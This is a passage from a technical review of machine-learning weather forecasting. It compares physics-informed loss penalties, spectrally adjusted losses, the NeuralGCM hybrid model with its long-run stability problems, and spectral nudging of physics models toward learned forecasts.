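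The network is small, with four layers and a grid of 32 by 64 cells, each about 625 km wide at the equator. Its developers trained it on data from 1979–2015 and tested it on data from 2017–2018 against ClimODE, which treats weather as continuous transport, and ClimaX, a standard transformer. They retrained ClimaX without the large preliminary training run it normally gets.

| RMSE | PINN-Cast | ClimODE | ClimaX |
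|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 6 h (°C) | 0.83 | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, 36 h (°C) | 1.44 | 1.75 | 2.49 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m, 6 h (m/s) | 0.92 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| Eastward wind at 10 m, 36 h (m/s) | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.95 |

We cannot tell how much of this lead comes from the penalties, because PINN-Cast also has a new attention mechanism and layers that update their hidden values by solving a learned differential equation. The developers tested a plain transformer, versions with only the new attention or only the new layers, and the full model. They did not test both changes together without the penalties, so the full model's improvement over the versions with one change could come from combining the two.

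*PIANO* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports the best results among physics-informed forecasters on the same coarse grid, but it takes its physics from ClimODE and mainly adds a different way of training on sequences.

*GenONet* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training a network for very short-range rainfall forecasts both with and without a penalty based on the conservation of moisture. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, the version with the penalty detected rain better and gave fewer false alarms at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 mm an hour.

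As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of two quarter-degree global forecast models that differ only in whether they were trained with an equation penalty.

### When the true weather breaks the rule

The temperature term above looks like a law of physics, but on a typical forecaster's grid a perfect forecast would violate it. Suppose cold air moves east at 20 m/s across a grid with one-degree cells, about 111 km wide. At its leading edge is a front one cell wide, across which the temperature rises from 0 to 10°C. The air moves without heating or mixing. In six hours the front travels 432 km, or 3.9 cells. For a point inside the front at the start, the formula requires a cooling of

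$$u\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta x}\,\Delta t=432\ \text{km}\times\frac{10\,^\circ\text{C}}{111\ \text{km}}\approx 39\,^\circ\text{C}$$

The actual cooling cannot exceed 10°C, because the air behind the front is at 0°C. The residual for a perfect forecast is therefore at least 29°C over the six hours. Two cells further east, the whole front passes in the time between the two maps. The temperature drops by 10°C, but the gradient is zero in both maps, so the formula gives no change.

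A network can reduce these residuals by spreading the front over several cells, so the penalty encourages blur. Shorter time steps would help, as would comparing each temperature with the one at the air's departure point, as PARADIS does with its hidden values. Neither remedy would account for the heat released by condensation or the warming of sinking air, which the equation leaves out. PINN-Cast's equation also uses gradients per grid cell without converting them to metres, although cells shrink towards the poles. The paper describes the result as encouraging consistency of direction, not an exact balance.

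Hydrostatic balance avoids the time-step problem because it relates quantities at a single instant. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, tried it on a global network with 8.5 million parameters and six levels between 850 and 50 hPa. They measured each layer's imbalance in degrees, using the average of the temperatures at its top and bottom as the layer's temperature. In ERA5, the imbalance is about 0.2°C near the ground even when the calculation uses all 37 levels. With six levels, the imbalance is considerably larger, especially high up.

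The first attempt used a hard constraint, which calculated each level's temperature from the thickness of the layer and the temperature of the level below. This failed because the rule fixes only the average temperature of two adjacent levels, so an error of +1°C at one level becomes −1°C at the next, and each layer adds another error.

They then tried a soft constraint that tolerates small imbalances:

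$$f(r)=\frac{(r/\alpha)^2}{1+e^{\,1-(r/\alpha)^2}}$$

When the imbalance $r$ is half of $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.08, about a third of the plain square. When $r$ is twice $\alpha$, it is 3.8, close to the plain square of 4. Subramaniam and colleagues set $\alpha$ for each layer from the imbalances in ERA5. The strictest of their three versions mainly penalizes imbalances above the ERA5 median, about 0.26°C in the lowest layer. The mildest mainly penalizes those above the 95th percentile, about 1.5°C.

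They fine-tuned a trained network with each version and ran forecasts twice a week through 2017 and 2018. Stricter penalties gave larger errors in 500 and 250 hPa height over a single step, but smaller ones after about a week. With the strictest penalty, the error in 850 hPa height took about a day longer to reach 60 m. Errors in 850 hPa temperature and humidity hardly changed.

Subramaniam and colleagues do not describe a control network given the same extra training without the penalty. However, extra training alone would not easily explain why stricter versions gave better results. Smoothing is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the lowest layers, the strictest version's imbalance fell within days from about 0.7°C to less than 0.05°C, below the level in ERA5. In other learned models, unusually good hydrostatic balance was probably a sign of smoothing. The anomaly correlation, which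 does not improve merely because the forecast anomalies are weaker, rose only modestly, and the paper reports no energy spectra. A ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma does suggest a real improvement. The original network put strong winds northwest of the eye, where the pressure gradient was too weak to support them. The strictest version removed those winds and slightly strengthened the ones in the eastern eyewall.

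### Conflicting gradients and the choice of weight

The larger single-step errors are a sign that the two parts of the loss conflict. At each training step, the computer changes the network's parameters by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that most reduces the total loss. If $g_d$ is the gradient of the forecast error and $g_p$ the gradient of the penalty, the forecast error changes by approximately

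$$-\eta\left(|g_d|^2+\lambda\,g_d\cdot g_p\right)$$

When the gradients of the data loss, $g_d$, and the physics penalty, $g_p$, point in similar directions, one step reduces both terms. Suppose instead that they are 120° apart and that $g_p$ is ten times as long as $g_d$. With $|g_d|=1$, the product $g_d\cdot g_p$ is −5. A penalty weight of 0.1 then halves the improvement in the forecast, a weight of 0.2 cancels it, and any larger weight makes the forecast worse. The lengths and the angle change during training, so a weight that works early may be too large later.

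Developers choose weights by trial and error. Subramaniam and colleagues used 0.001 for the lowest two layers and 0.0001 for the others. A second set of runs, with 0.0001 for every layer, gave similar results, so their conclusion does not depend on the first choice of weights.

### Scoring strength and position separately

A training loss can avoid penalising the true weather by comparing the forecast's physical properties with those of ERA5 instead of with zero. For example, a penalty on the difference between their energy spectra vanishes for a perfect forecast at any grid spacing. But matching the spectrum is not enough, because random noise can have the right energy at every scale. NeuralGCM's training loss therefore combines a spectral term with several other errors, each with its own weight. Subich and colleagues eliminated the extra weights by rearranging the squared error.

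They split both maps into spherical harmonics. At one wavenumber, let $a$ be the amplitude of the forecast and $b$ that of the truth, each the square root of the energy at that scale. Let $\rho$ be the coherence, which is the correlation between the two patterns. The squared error at that scale is

$$a^2+b^2-2ab\rho=(a-b)^2+2ab(1-\rho)$$

On the right, the first term measures the error in strength and the second the error in position. The second term contains $a$, so a network can reduce its penalty for misplaced weather by making all weather weaker. This is how the double penalty leads to blur. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$, then summed over all wavenumbers $k$:

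$$\text{AMSE}=\sum_k\left[(a_k-b_k)^2+2\max(a_k^2,b_k^2)(1-\rho_k)\right]$$

The table shows both losses at a scale where the truth has amplitude 1 and the network can reach a coherence of at most 0.5.

| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

When the forecast's amplitude is below the natural amplitude, the position term no longer depends on $a$, so weakening the forecast does not lower the loss. The adjusted loss is therefore lowest at the natural amplitude, however poor the coherence.

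Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast with this loss on data from 2016 to 2021, first on single steps and finally on three-day forecasts. This took 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. The improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km compares two different limits. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of its energy at wavelengths of 1,250 km. The fine-tuned version had no clear cut-off of this kind, so Subich and colleagues used the wavelength of about 160 km, below which its long forecasts contained too much energy. A version fine-tuned only on single steps became noisy at 450 km and was less accurate.

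The sharper model was much better at forecasting storm strength. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original model's forecasts were too weak, especially at longer lead times. The sharper model kept storms about as strong as in the ECMWF analysis, which is itself somewhat too weak, and predicted their positions as well as the original did. Its forecasts of strong surface winds at North American weather stations were also more realistic.

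To check whether extra training alone had made the forecasts sharper, Subich and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on the same schedule with plain squared error and with absolute error. Both versions remained too smooth, so the sharpness comes from the adjusted loss. Most of the gain in accuracy, however, may come from the extra training. The team treated nine forecasts started 12 hours apart as an ensemble and calculated its CRPS. For 500 hPa height at 7.5 days, the adjusted loss reduced the score by 5.7%, while extra training with squared error reduced it by 4.2%. For 850 hPa eastward wind at five days, the adjusted version was no better than the original. It was worse for short-range rainfall, because waves are a poor way to describe something patchy and never negative.

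### The adjusted loss in other models

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, tested the same loss on a one-degree forecaster from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Fine-tuning with it kept much more small-scale energy and raised RMSE by only a few per cent. It also improved the match between wind and pressure in intense storms. In three-day forecasts, the version trained on squared error more often made the central pressure too low and the winds too weak, although lower pressure should bring stronger winds. The fine-tuned version more often underestimated the storm's strength in both pressure and wind.

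Energy in the height field varies by a factor of more than a million between scales, and in humidity by about a thousand, so Dunstan and colleagues had to add weights to the loss for each variable and for each wavenumber. They say they did not search for the best settings.

The adjusted loss also failed to remove a honeycomb pattern that followed the network's internal mesh. The pattern was most obvious in the geostrophic wind, which depends on differences between neighbouring points. Dunstan and colleagues therefore trained another version to match the horizontal gradients of ERA5 as well as its values. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its wavenumber, so small-scale faults count for more. In forecasts of storm Ciarán, which hit northwestern Europe in November 2023, the honeycomb disappeared. But RMSE rose, and at long lead times the forecasts placed the storm too far west. Combining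 the gradient term with the adjusted loss, and also scoring wind speed separately from direction, brought RMSE back close to the original's and kept most of the physical improvements.

Canada's weather service, where Subich and colleagues developed the loss, has so far not used it in its main forecast. In April 2026, Separovic, Husain and colleagues described two versions of GEML, the learned model that steers the service's physics model, in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*. They assigned the version trained on squared error to the medium-range system due to start in May. They were still exploring the version trained on the adjusted loss for a separate 84-hour forecast.

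Their results help to explain the choice. The adjusted version matched the other version's coherence at all scales for about five days, then had lower coherence at large scales. Its effective resolution for moving weather systems improved from about 2,500 to 1,250 km by a strict measure, a smaller gain than in the GraphCast experiment. When it steered the physics model, short-range forecasts were better, but errors were up to 10% larger beyond day three in winter and day six in summer. Separovic and colleagues also changed which scales and variables the learned forecast controlled, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

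*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) also applies the method to research models, in a study of global forecasting on a quarter-degree grid.

### Learning which errors belong together

The adjusted loss scores each variable separately, so a forecast could have the right amount of detail in wind and in pressure even if the two are inconsistent with each other. *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making the loss depend on which errors normally occur together.

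Take two errors, one in the pressure gradient and one in the wind speed, each scaled to a typical size of 1. They might have a correlation of 0.9, because a forecast that makes a storm too strong usually gets both too high. A loss that accounts for this correlation is

$$J=\varepsilon^{\top}C^{-1}\varepsilon,\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If both errors are +1, $J$ is about 1.05. If one is +1 and the other −1, so that the wind is too weak for its pressure gradient, $J$ is 20. Plain squared error gives 2 in both cases.

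For a global forecast, the matrix $C$ would have more than a trillion entries. Fan and colleagues avoid it with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the weather map and a decoder restores it. Theirs represents 69 variables on a 1.4° grid with about one thirty-second as many numbers, called the latent space. Efficient compression removes redundancy, so errors in the compressed numbers are nearly uncorrelated and a simple sum of squares can stand in for the matrix. The loss compares the encoded forecast with the encoded ERA5 map:

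$$J=\sum_j\left(\frac{\varepsilon_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the error in latent number $j$. Training adjusts the $\sigma_j$ along with the network. The loss is lowest when $\sigma_j^2$ equals the average squared error, so the developers do not have to set thousands of weights by hand.

The approximation works only near realistic weather maps, where the decoder responds almost linearly, so Fan and colleagues first trained their forecaster with an ordinary loss. They then fine-tuned two copies on the same schedule, with chains of up to 12 six-hour steps, using the ordinary loss for one and the latent loss for the other. The comparison is therefore one of the cleaner tests of a training loss.

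For the first five days the two versions were about equally accurate, with RMSE differing by less than 2% for 48 of the 69 variables. After that, the ordinary version had lower errors for every variable, but its winds weakened, losing 27% of their kinetic energy by day ten and 41% by day 20. The latent version lost an average of 3.6% over 30 days. No single forecast can follow the actual weather for 30 days, so the long runs test whether the simulated weather stays realistic.

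Fan and colleagues measured geostrophic balance at 500 hPa between 30° and 60°N by dividing the size of the ageostrophic wind by that of the full wind. This ratio stayed steady in the latent version, at an average of 1.7% below ERA5, but not in the ordinary version. After day 15, almost every forecast from the ordinary version developed a persistent easterly geostrophic wind that is absent from ERA5.

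They also started both versions from maps without any wavenumbers above 6, which left only the largest weather patterns. A realistic model should rebuild the missing detail as large weather systems generate smaller ones. In ERA5, the removed scales hold about 0.21% of the variation in 500 hPa height. In the ordinary version, this share rose to 0.05% in six days and stopped there, while in the latent version it kept rising for two weeks and settled close to the ERA5 value.

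Fan and colleagues also used each version for data assimilation with artificial observations taken from ERA5. The latent version gave more accurate analyses for 66 of 69 variables, with errors 2.7% lower on average, but the difference almost vanished with real observations.

The method gives the developer little control over the physics. The encoder learns whatever relationships ERA5 contains, including faulty ones, and no setting corresponds to a particular physical law. The loss also has no term for the total amounts of air and water, so these can still drift.

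### After training ends

All these losses act only during training, so errors can still grow unchecked when the network runs. In 60-day runs by Subramaniam and colleagues, the hydrostatic imbalance between 250 and 100 hPa shrank at first and then increased again. The fine-tuned GraphCast, trained on forecasts of up to three days, accumulated too much small-scale energy in longer forecasts. Subich and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that their sharper forecasts behave better in conditions outside the training data, such as a future climate.

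## Training a neural network inside a physics model

A physics solver works at every step of the forecast, whereas a penalty in the training loss acts only during training. In the tightest form of hybrid coupling, the solver calculates how air, heat and moisture move around the globe, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds, radiation and turbulence, which the solver leaves out. The main example is NeuralGCM, which Google Research introduced in 2023 with partners including ECMWF. GCM stands for general circulation model, a physics-based model of the whole atmosphere. In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and connected it to the solver afterwards.

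### Replacing or correcting existing formulas

A conventional model calculates the change in the atmospheric state $x$ as

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t}=\Phi(x)+P(x)$$

where $\Phi$ is the dynamical core and $P$ is the sum of the parameterisations. Most of the program goes into $P$. In the US atmosphere model built around the FV3 dynamical core, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, counted 42,387 lines of code for the core and 334,191 for the parameterisations.

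One older arrangement replaces part of $P$ with a network. Developers typically run a model that simulates rising columns of moist air directly, average its output over the cells of a coarser grid, and train the network to predict the heating and drying in each coarse cell. The network then replaces the old formula in a climate model. *Beyond the Training Data* describes convection networks of this type in ICON, which conserved heat content less well than the formula they replaced. Beucler and colleagues add that modellers must recalibrate a learned parameterisation in ICON together with the existing schemes. Modellers often tune formulas so that their errors offset each other, and replacing one formula with a more accurate network can remove that offset.

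Such networks also learn the faults of the fine-grid model. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) listed instability, climate drift and large biases as common problems, and judged that hybrids of this kind could not yet compete with conventional climate models under realistic conditions.

The other arrangement keeps all of $P$ and adds a learned correction. Suppose a model's six-hour forecasts for some region end up 0.3°C too warm under clear skies and about right under cloud. A network that receives the model's state can learn to cool the region by 0.05°C an hour when the sky is clear and to do nothing otherwise, which a fixed correction could not do. A centre such as ECMWF already has training data, because the difference between each analysis and the short IFS forecast used to make it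 estimates the model's error. The correction can also run during data assimilation, which makes the short forecast less biased. But if a satellite instrument reads 0.3°C too cold, the network would learn the same cooling, and the difference between analysis and forecast does not by itself show whether the model or the instrument is wrong.

Researchers have also taken the training target from a finer model. Kochkov and colleagues mention work that used X-SHiELD, a US model with a grid fine enough to simulate deep convection, to train corrections for a coarse climate model. They judge that corrections have reduced some biases of very coarse models but left them considerably worse than the best conventional models.

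A correction is safer than a learned parameterisation, which leaves the model without part of its physics if it fails. Switching off a correction restores the original model. But the corrected model still has to run all of its old formulas, so it saves no computing time.

### One time step of NeuralGCM

NeuralGCM drops $P$ altogether and puts one network, $\Psi$, in its place:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t}=\Phi(x)+\Psi(x)$$

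A forecast starts with an encoder that converts ERA5 data from fixed pressures to the solver's 32 levels, which are set at fixed fractions of the surface pressure and so follow the terrain. The encoder calculates the surface pressure in each column, interpolates the other variables to the new levels, and adds a small correction from its own neural network. Interpolation alone leaves wind and pressure slightly mismatched, which would set off fast ripples in the solver, called gravity waves, that contaminate the forecast. The learned correction prevents most of these waves.

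The solver then calculates rates of change from the primitive equations, the standard equations for large-scale air motion under hydrostatic balance. It tracks temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice and two fields that together describe the horizontal wind.

The network processes one vertical column at a time, using the same weights for every column. Its inputs are the column's values and their horizontal gradients, sunlight, sea surface temperature, sea ice, terrain, and a short list of numbers learned for each location. Its outputs are rates of change for wind, temperature and moisture at every level. Because the network processes columns separately, the solver computes nearly all the movement of weather between them.

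The model adds the two sets of rates together. In the version with a 1.4° grid, each solver step covers six minutes. If colder air blowing in cools a point by 0.6°C an hour and the network adds 0.2°C an hour for condensation, the temperature there falls by 0.04°C in that step. The solver recalculates its rates at every step. The network, which takes about one and a half times as much computation as a solver step, recalculates only every 30 minutes, so its 0.2°C an hour applies for five steps. A filter then damps the smallest waves to keep the calculation stable.

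When the forecast is complete, a decoder converts it back to pressure levels. It calculates the height of each level from temperature and moisture, assuming hydrostatic balance, then applies another learned correction. This correction adjusts temperature and height separately, so the output fields, unlike the solver's, may not be in exact hydrostatic balance.

### Training through the solver

Offline training teaches a network to predict the rate of change missing from the physics model, using real atmospheric states as inputs. It doesn't test how the network performs when its own errors feed back into those inputs.

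An offline test does not distinguish between two networks that make the same error when they start from real weather, even if their forecasts later diverge. For example, both networks might heat the air 0.02°C an hour too much from that start. Once the air is too warm, the first adds another 1% of the temperature error each hour, while the second removes 1%. Both forecasts are 0.02°C too warm after one hour, but after five days the first is 4.6°C too warm and the second 1.4°C.

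NeuralGCM's developers trained online, which means that they ran network and solver together for up to several days and adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the error $L$ at the end. To do so, they need to know how each weight affected that error. Over $N$ steps,

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_N}\,\frac{\partial x_N}{\partial x_n}\,\frac{\partial x_n}{\partial \theta}$$

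where the last factor is the direct effect of the weights on step $n$. The middle factor is how much a small change in the weather at step $n$ alters the weather at step $N$, and all the steps in between pass through the solver. A differentiable solver is one for which software can calculate this factor automatically. Most existing models were not written this way. Some centres maintain separate programs that calculate such sensitivities, but Beucler and colleagues note that these are expensive to build and keep up. The NeuralGCM team wrote a new solver in 8,609 lines.

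Training began with forecasts of six or 12 hours and lengthened them to three days for most versions and five days for the ensemble. On the coarsest grid, 2.8°, a three-day forecast takes 360 solver steps. When training stopped at 12-hour forecasts, the model was less accurate and tended to become unstable after about 13 days. When trained on one-hour forecasts, which call the network only once, it failed within a few days. This last setup is close to offline training, so its failure is the most direct evidence of what offline training misses, although it comes from one model.

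Longer training forecasts bring back the double penalty, so the developers filtered both forecast and ERA5 before comparing them, removing more of the small scales as lead time grew. They used the errors of ECMWF's HRES to estimate which scales were still predictable. Two smaller loss terms penalised unrealistic energy spectra and persistent bias. When they used plain squared error instead on the 2.8° grid, RMSE improved by several per cent but the spectrum deteriorated as the forecast went on. A solver inside the model evidently does not prevent blur by itself, since the network can learn to weaken any features the solver sharpens. Kochkov and colleagues say purely learned models could use the same loss terms.

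A version trained without the solver was less accurate regardless of the amount of training data. This comparison overstates the solver's benefit, because a network confined to single columns is poorly suited to learning how wind carries weather horizontally, the one process the solver had been handling. The solver also did not reduce the need for data. Both versions improved at about the same rate with more years of training data, and the hybrid stopped benefiting after 21 years.

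### Forecast skill in 2023

The first tests of NeuralGCM covered 732 forecasts from 2020. For the first few days, its finest deterministic version, with a 0.7° grid, was about as accurate as GraphCast, somewhat better for the height of pressure surfaces and somewhat worse for humidity. Its energy spectrum was closer to ERA5's than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were, and it hardly changed with lead time, whereas GraphCast's got worse. HRES forecasts were still sharper. NeuralGCM's mixed results on the conservation and balance tests of PhysMetrics.Weather are consistent with these findings.

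The ensemble version attracted more attention because no learned model had matched ECMWF's ensemble before. It has a 1.4° grid, and its members differ because random patterns are fed into the encoder and the network. Training adjusts how large the patterns are and how long they last. Two of them last about 100 hours after training, nearly as long as the longest training forecast, so they act like settings that differ between members but barely change during a run. The training loss is the CRPS, computed both at grid points and for individual spherical harmonics. The spherical-harmonic term rewards members whose distant regions vary together realistically, and Kochkov and colleagues found it critical.

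Beyond two days, this ensemble's errors were lower than those of ECMWF's ensemble, or within 1% of them, for almost every variable except humidity at 850 hPa at long lead times. The spread between its members also matched the size of its errors. ECMWF's ensemble was better at the shortest lead times. The comparison used a 1.5° grid, which discards most of the detail that ECMWF's much finer model provides, so it is weak evidence of how well either ensemble forecasts local weather.

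### Learning rain from satellites

The 2023 version could not forecast rain. Its network returned only the net change of water in each column, which gives rainfall minus evaporation but not rainfall alone. It had also learned from ERA5, whose rainfall data are poor. Online training needs only data to compare the forecast with, so Yuval and colleagues could train a new version on IMERG, a NASA satellite record of rainfall, using data from 2001–2018. They first described this version in 2024, and *Science Advances* published their paper in 2026.

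A small additional network predicts the rain $P_r$ from each column, with a ReLU to rule out negative values. Evaporation $E$ then follows from the column's water budget:

$$E=P_r+\frac{p_s}{g}\int_0^1\left(\frac{dq}{dt}\right)_{\Psi}d\sigma$$

Here $q$ is all the water in the air, $\sigma$ is pressure as a fraction of the surface pressure $p_s$, and the integral is the net water that the main network adds. If that network removes 2 mm from a column and the rain network predicts 3 mm of rain, evaporation must have been 1 mm. As in the corrected FuXi, the water budget balances even if a term is wrong. A prediction of 4 mm of rain would give 2 mm of evaporation. Another version predicts evaporation and derives the rain. Yuval and colleagues found it better in many respects, but it sometimes produces negative rain.

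ERA5's humidity and IMERG's rain are inconsistent, so a network cannot match both. The developers cut the scaling factor for humidity a hundredfold, which reduced humidity to about 3% of the total loss, compared with 10% for rain and 20% for evaporation.

On a 2.8° grid, the resulting model beat ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting rain on all 15 days by CRPS and several other measures. Its advantage for daily rain also held against GPCP, a second record not used in training, which is a fairer test because scoring against IMERG favours a model trained on IMERG. The model was less accurate than ECMWF's ensemble for other variables. It also tended to concentrate rain at certain hours of the day, probably because its rain was scored only as six-hour totals during training.

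In 20-year runs with observed sea temperatures, the model's average rainfall was wrong by 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 mm for 37 conventional climate models. Over land, the errors were 0.30 and 0.76 mm a day. The model's error for rainfall on the wettest day of the year over land was 38–54% lower than in three conventional models, but it still produced too few of the most extreme falls in the tropics.

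### Against purely learned ensembles

Purely learned ensembles have since caught up. *U-Cast* (2026) presents a deliberately simple one and compares it with NeuralGCM's ensemble, Google DeepMind's GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The table gives the CRPS for 500 hPa geopotential in 2020, in m²/s² (lower is better).

| Ensemble | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 22.4 | 58.3 | 262 |
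| NeuralGCM | 22.9 | 54.6 | 254 |
| GenCast | 20.2 | 54.3 | 254 |
| U-Cast | 19.6 | 53.5 | 253 |

NeuralGCM is 13% worse than GenCast at a lead time of one day, but the two are nearly equal from day three, even though NeuralGCM's grid is more than five times as coarse. This comparison covers only one variable, a smooth one that suits a coarse grid.

Newer learned models have also improved on GenCast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a successor, FGN. Even a restricted version, about the size of GenCast and without multi-step training, matched or beat GenCast on 91% of targets, with an average improvement of 2.7%. *WeatherNext 3*, from Google DeepMind, trains directly on satellite rainfall and weather-station readings, so learning from observations no longer distinguishes NeuralGCM. It predicts surface weather hourly on a 0.1° grid, and its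 developers report better rain forecasts than earlier global models of either kind.

NeuralGCM is now used mostly at longer ranges, where a stable solver and ensembles that need little computing power matter more than fine detail. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) ran 1,000 simulations with the rain-trained version, each covering 1 December 2024 to the end of January 2025. Yuval (2026), in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, reports that the University of Chicago and India's agriculture ministry used NeuralGCM and one other model in a pilot scheme to predict the start of the 2025 monsoon. Google is now developing NeuralGCM for forecasts of weeks to months.

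### Failures in long runs

A model that stays stable through a 15-day forecast may still fail in longer runs. Kochkov and colleagues completed 35 of 37 two-year runs on the 1.4° grid and 22 of 37 forty-year runs on the 2.8° grid. They compared only those 22 with conventional climate models, so the comparison leaves out the runs in which their model did worst.

The failures begin locally. In one run, the temperature looked normal on day 388. The next day, an unrealistically strong change appeared near the surface in the southern Indian Ocean, and by day 392 it had spread across the ocean. The solver's equations do not prevent this, because they use whatever heating the network supplies.

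Users have found that holding the global average surface pressure constant is a simple remedy. With this change to the 2.8° model, all 37 runs in *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability* (2025) lasted from 1980 to 2023. The physics model needed much the same correction as ACE2, which is purely learned.

The equations in NeuralGCM's solver conserve air, but the solver steps the logarithm of surface pressure, and small errors that cancel in the logarithm do not cancel in the pressure itself. If an error raises the logarithm by 0.01 over one half of the globe and lowers it by 0.01 over the other, a uniform 1,000 hPa becomes 1,010.05 and 990.05 hPa, and the average rises by 0.05 hPa. Repeated over years, such errors could take the pressure, which is one of the network's inputs, outside the range in its training data. Holding the average constant prevents this, but introduces a slight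 error whenever the real atmosphere gains or loses water vapour, because the vapour has weight too.

Yuval and colleagues instead let the network adjust surface pressure, which they say made multi-year runs much more stable. On its own, this change weakens the physics, because the network can now add air to one column without taking it from another. All 37 of their 20-year runs finished, as did 731 of 732 runs lasting 22 years. However, they had trained several copies from different random starting weights and kept the most stable one. The method does not reliably produce a stable model, and nobody can yet predict which copy will be stable.

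The finer-resolution versions are still less stable than the coarser ones. *Pre-trained model checkpoints*, the NeuralGCM team's guide to its released models, recommends the 1.4° ensemble for weather forecasts but says it runs reliably for only about six months. The 1.4° deterministic version runs reliably for about two years. For simulations lasting decades, the guide recommends the 2.8° versions trained on rainfall.

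### A network tied to its grid

At 2.8°, each cell is about 300 km wide at the equator, which Yuval calls too coarse for operational forecasts. Even the 0.7° version is nearly three times as coarse as GraphCast. Kochkov and colleagues say that the network learns to compensate for the solver's computational errors as well as to represent clouds and radiation. Those errors depend on the grid, so the trained network may not work well in a finer solver.

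The filter gives an idea of the size of the problem. At each step of length $\Delta t$, its gentler part multiplies a wave of wavenumber $\ell$ by

$$\exp\left[-\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell_{\max}}\right)^{6}\right],\qquad \tau=2\ \text{hours}$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the highest wavenumber on the grid, 63 at 2.8° and 127 at 1.4°. A wave about 1,270 km long has $\ell=31.5$. On the 2.8° grid it loses 17% of its strength in a day, and training teaches the network to compensate for that loss as far as it can. On the 1.4° grid the same wave loses only 0.3%. A network moved from the coarse grid to the fine one would go on compensating for damping that had all but disappeared, and the wave would grow too strong. The NeuralGCM team trained a separate network for each grid, which took from one day to three weeks.

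The filter also limits what the model can learn from training at finer resolution. Chen and colleagues note that the ensemble's spectral loss stops at wavenumber 80, or about 500 km, because the solver filters out shorter waves. This probably explains much of the missing energy they found at small scales.

Compensation also makes the network harder to interpret. The formula for rainfall minus evaporation assumes that the solver does all the horizontal transport and the network only adds or removes water. If the network also corrects the solver's transport errors, those corrections appear as false rain or evaporation. Maps from long runs at 1.4° contain clear grid-like artefacts, though Kochkov and colleagues could not establish that such corrections caused them.

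A single network represents every missing process, so a user cannot change one process on its own. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) notes that NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols and no separate land model. A conventional radiation formula takes the amount of carbon dioxide as an input, but in NeuralGCM its effect is only implicit in weights fitted to past decades, which puts the model at a disadvantage in any test under a warmer climate. On 4 November 2026 Ai2, the institute that develops ACE2, announced three years of funding from Google.org for a successor called NeuralGCM+, which will connect the atmosphere to an ocean model and restore some of the established physics.

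## Steering a weather model with a learned forecast

Spectral nudging, the looser form of hybrid coupling, uses a finished learned forecast to steer the large scales of a complete physics model. It is meant to combine the learned model's skill at large weather patterns with the physics model's fine detail. It also avoids NeuralGCM's dependence on one grid and keeps the hundreds of variables that forecasters use but learned models do not predict.

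Climate researchers already used nudging to keep regional models consistent with the surrounding large-scale weather. It became useful for global forecasting only when learned models could supply a better large-scale forecast within minutes. Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024) steered Canada's global physics model, GEM, with GraphCast in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*. At ECMWF, Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026) steered the IFS with a specially trained version of the AIFS in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*.

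### How hard the learned forecast pulls

ECMWF's version adds one term to the equations of the IFS:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t}=\text{IFS physics}-\frac{f(t)\,g(k)}{\tau}\,(X_{\text{IFS}}-X_{\text{AIFS}})$$

Here $X$ is a large-scale component of temperature or wind, and $\tau$ is the relaxation time, 12 hours. The factors $f$ and $g$ lie between 0 and 1 and weaken the pull early in the forecast and high in the atmosphere.

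The IFS takes steps of 450 seconds, so at full strength one step removes

$$\frac{450}{12\times3600}\approx 0.0104$$

or about 1% of the difference. If the IFS is 2°C warmer than the AIFS over a large region, the first step cools it by 0.02°C. With nothing else acting, 37% of the difference would remain after 12 hours and 13% after a day.

In practice, the IFS keeps creating new differences. Suppose its formulas warm the region by 0.01°C an hour more than the AIFS does. Without nudging, the gap would reach 1.2°C after five days. With nudging, it levels off at 0.12°C, where the pull offsets the extra warming. The nudged model therefore stays near the learned forecast without copying it. A change to its convection formulas, for example, still affects the scores.

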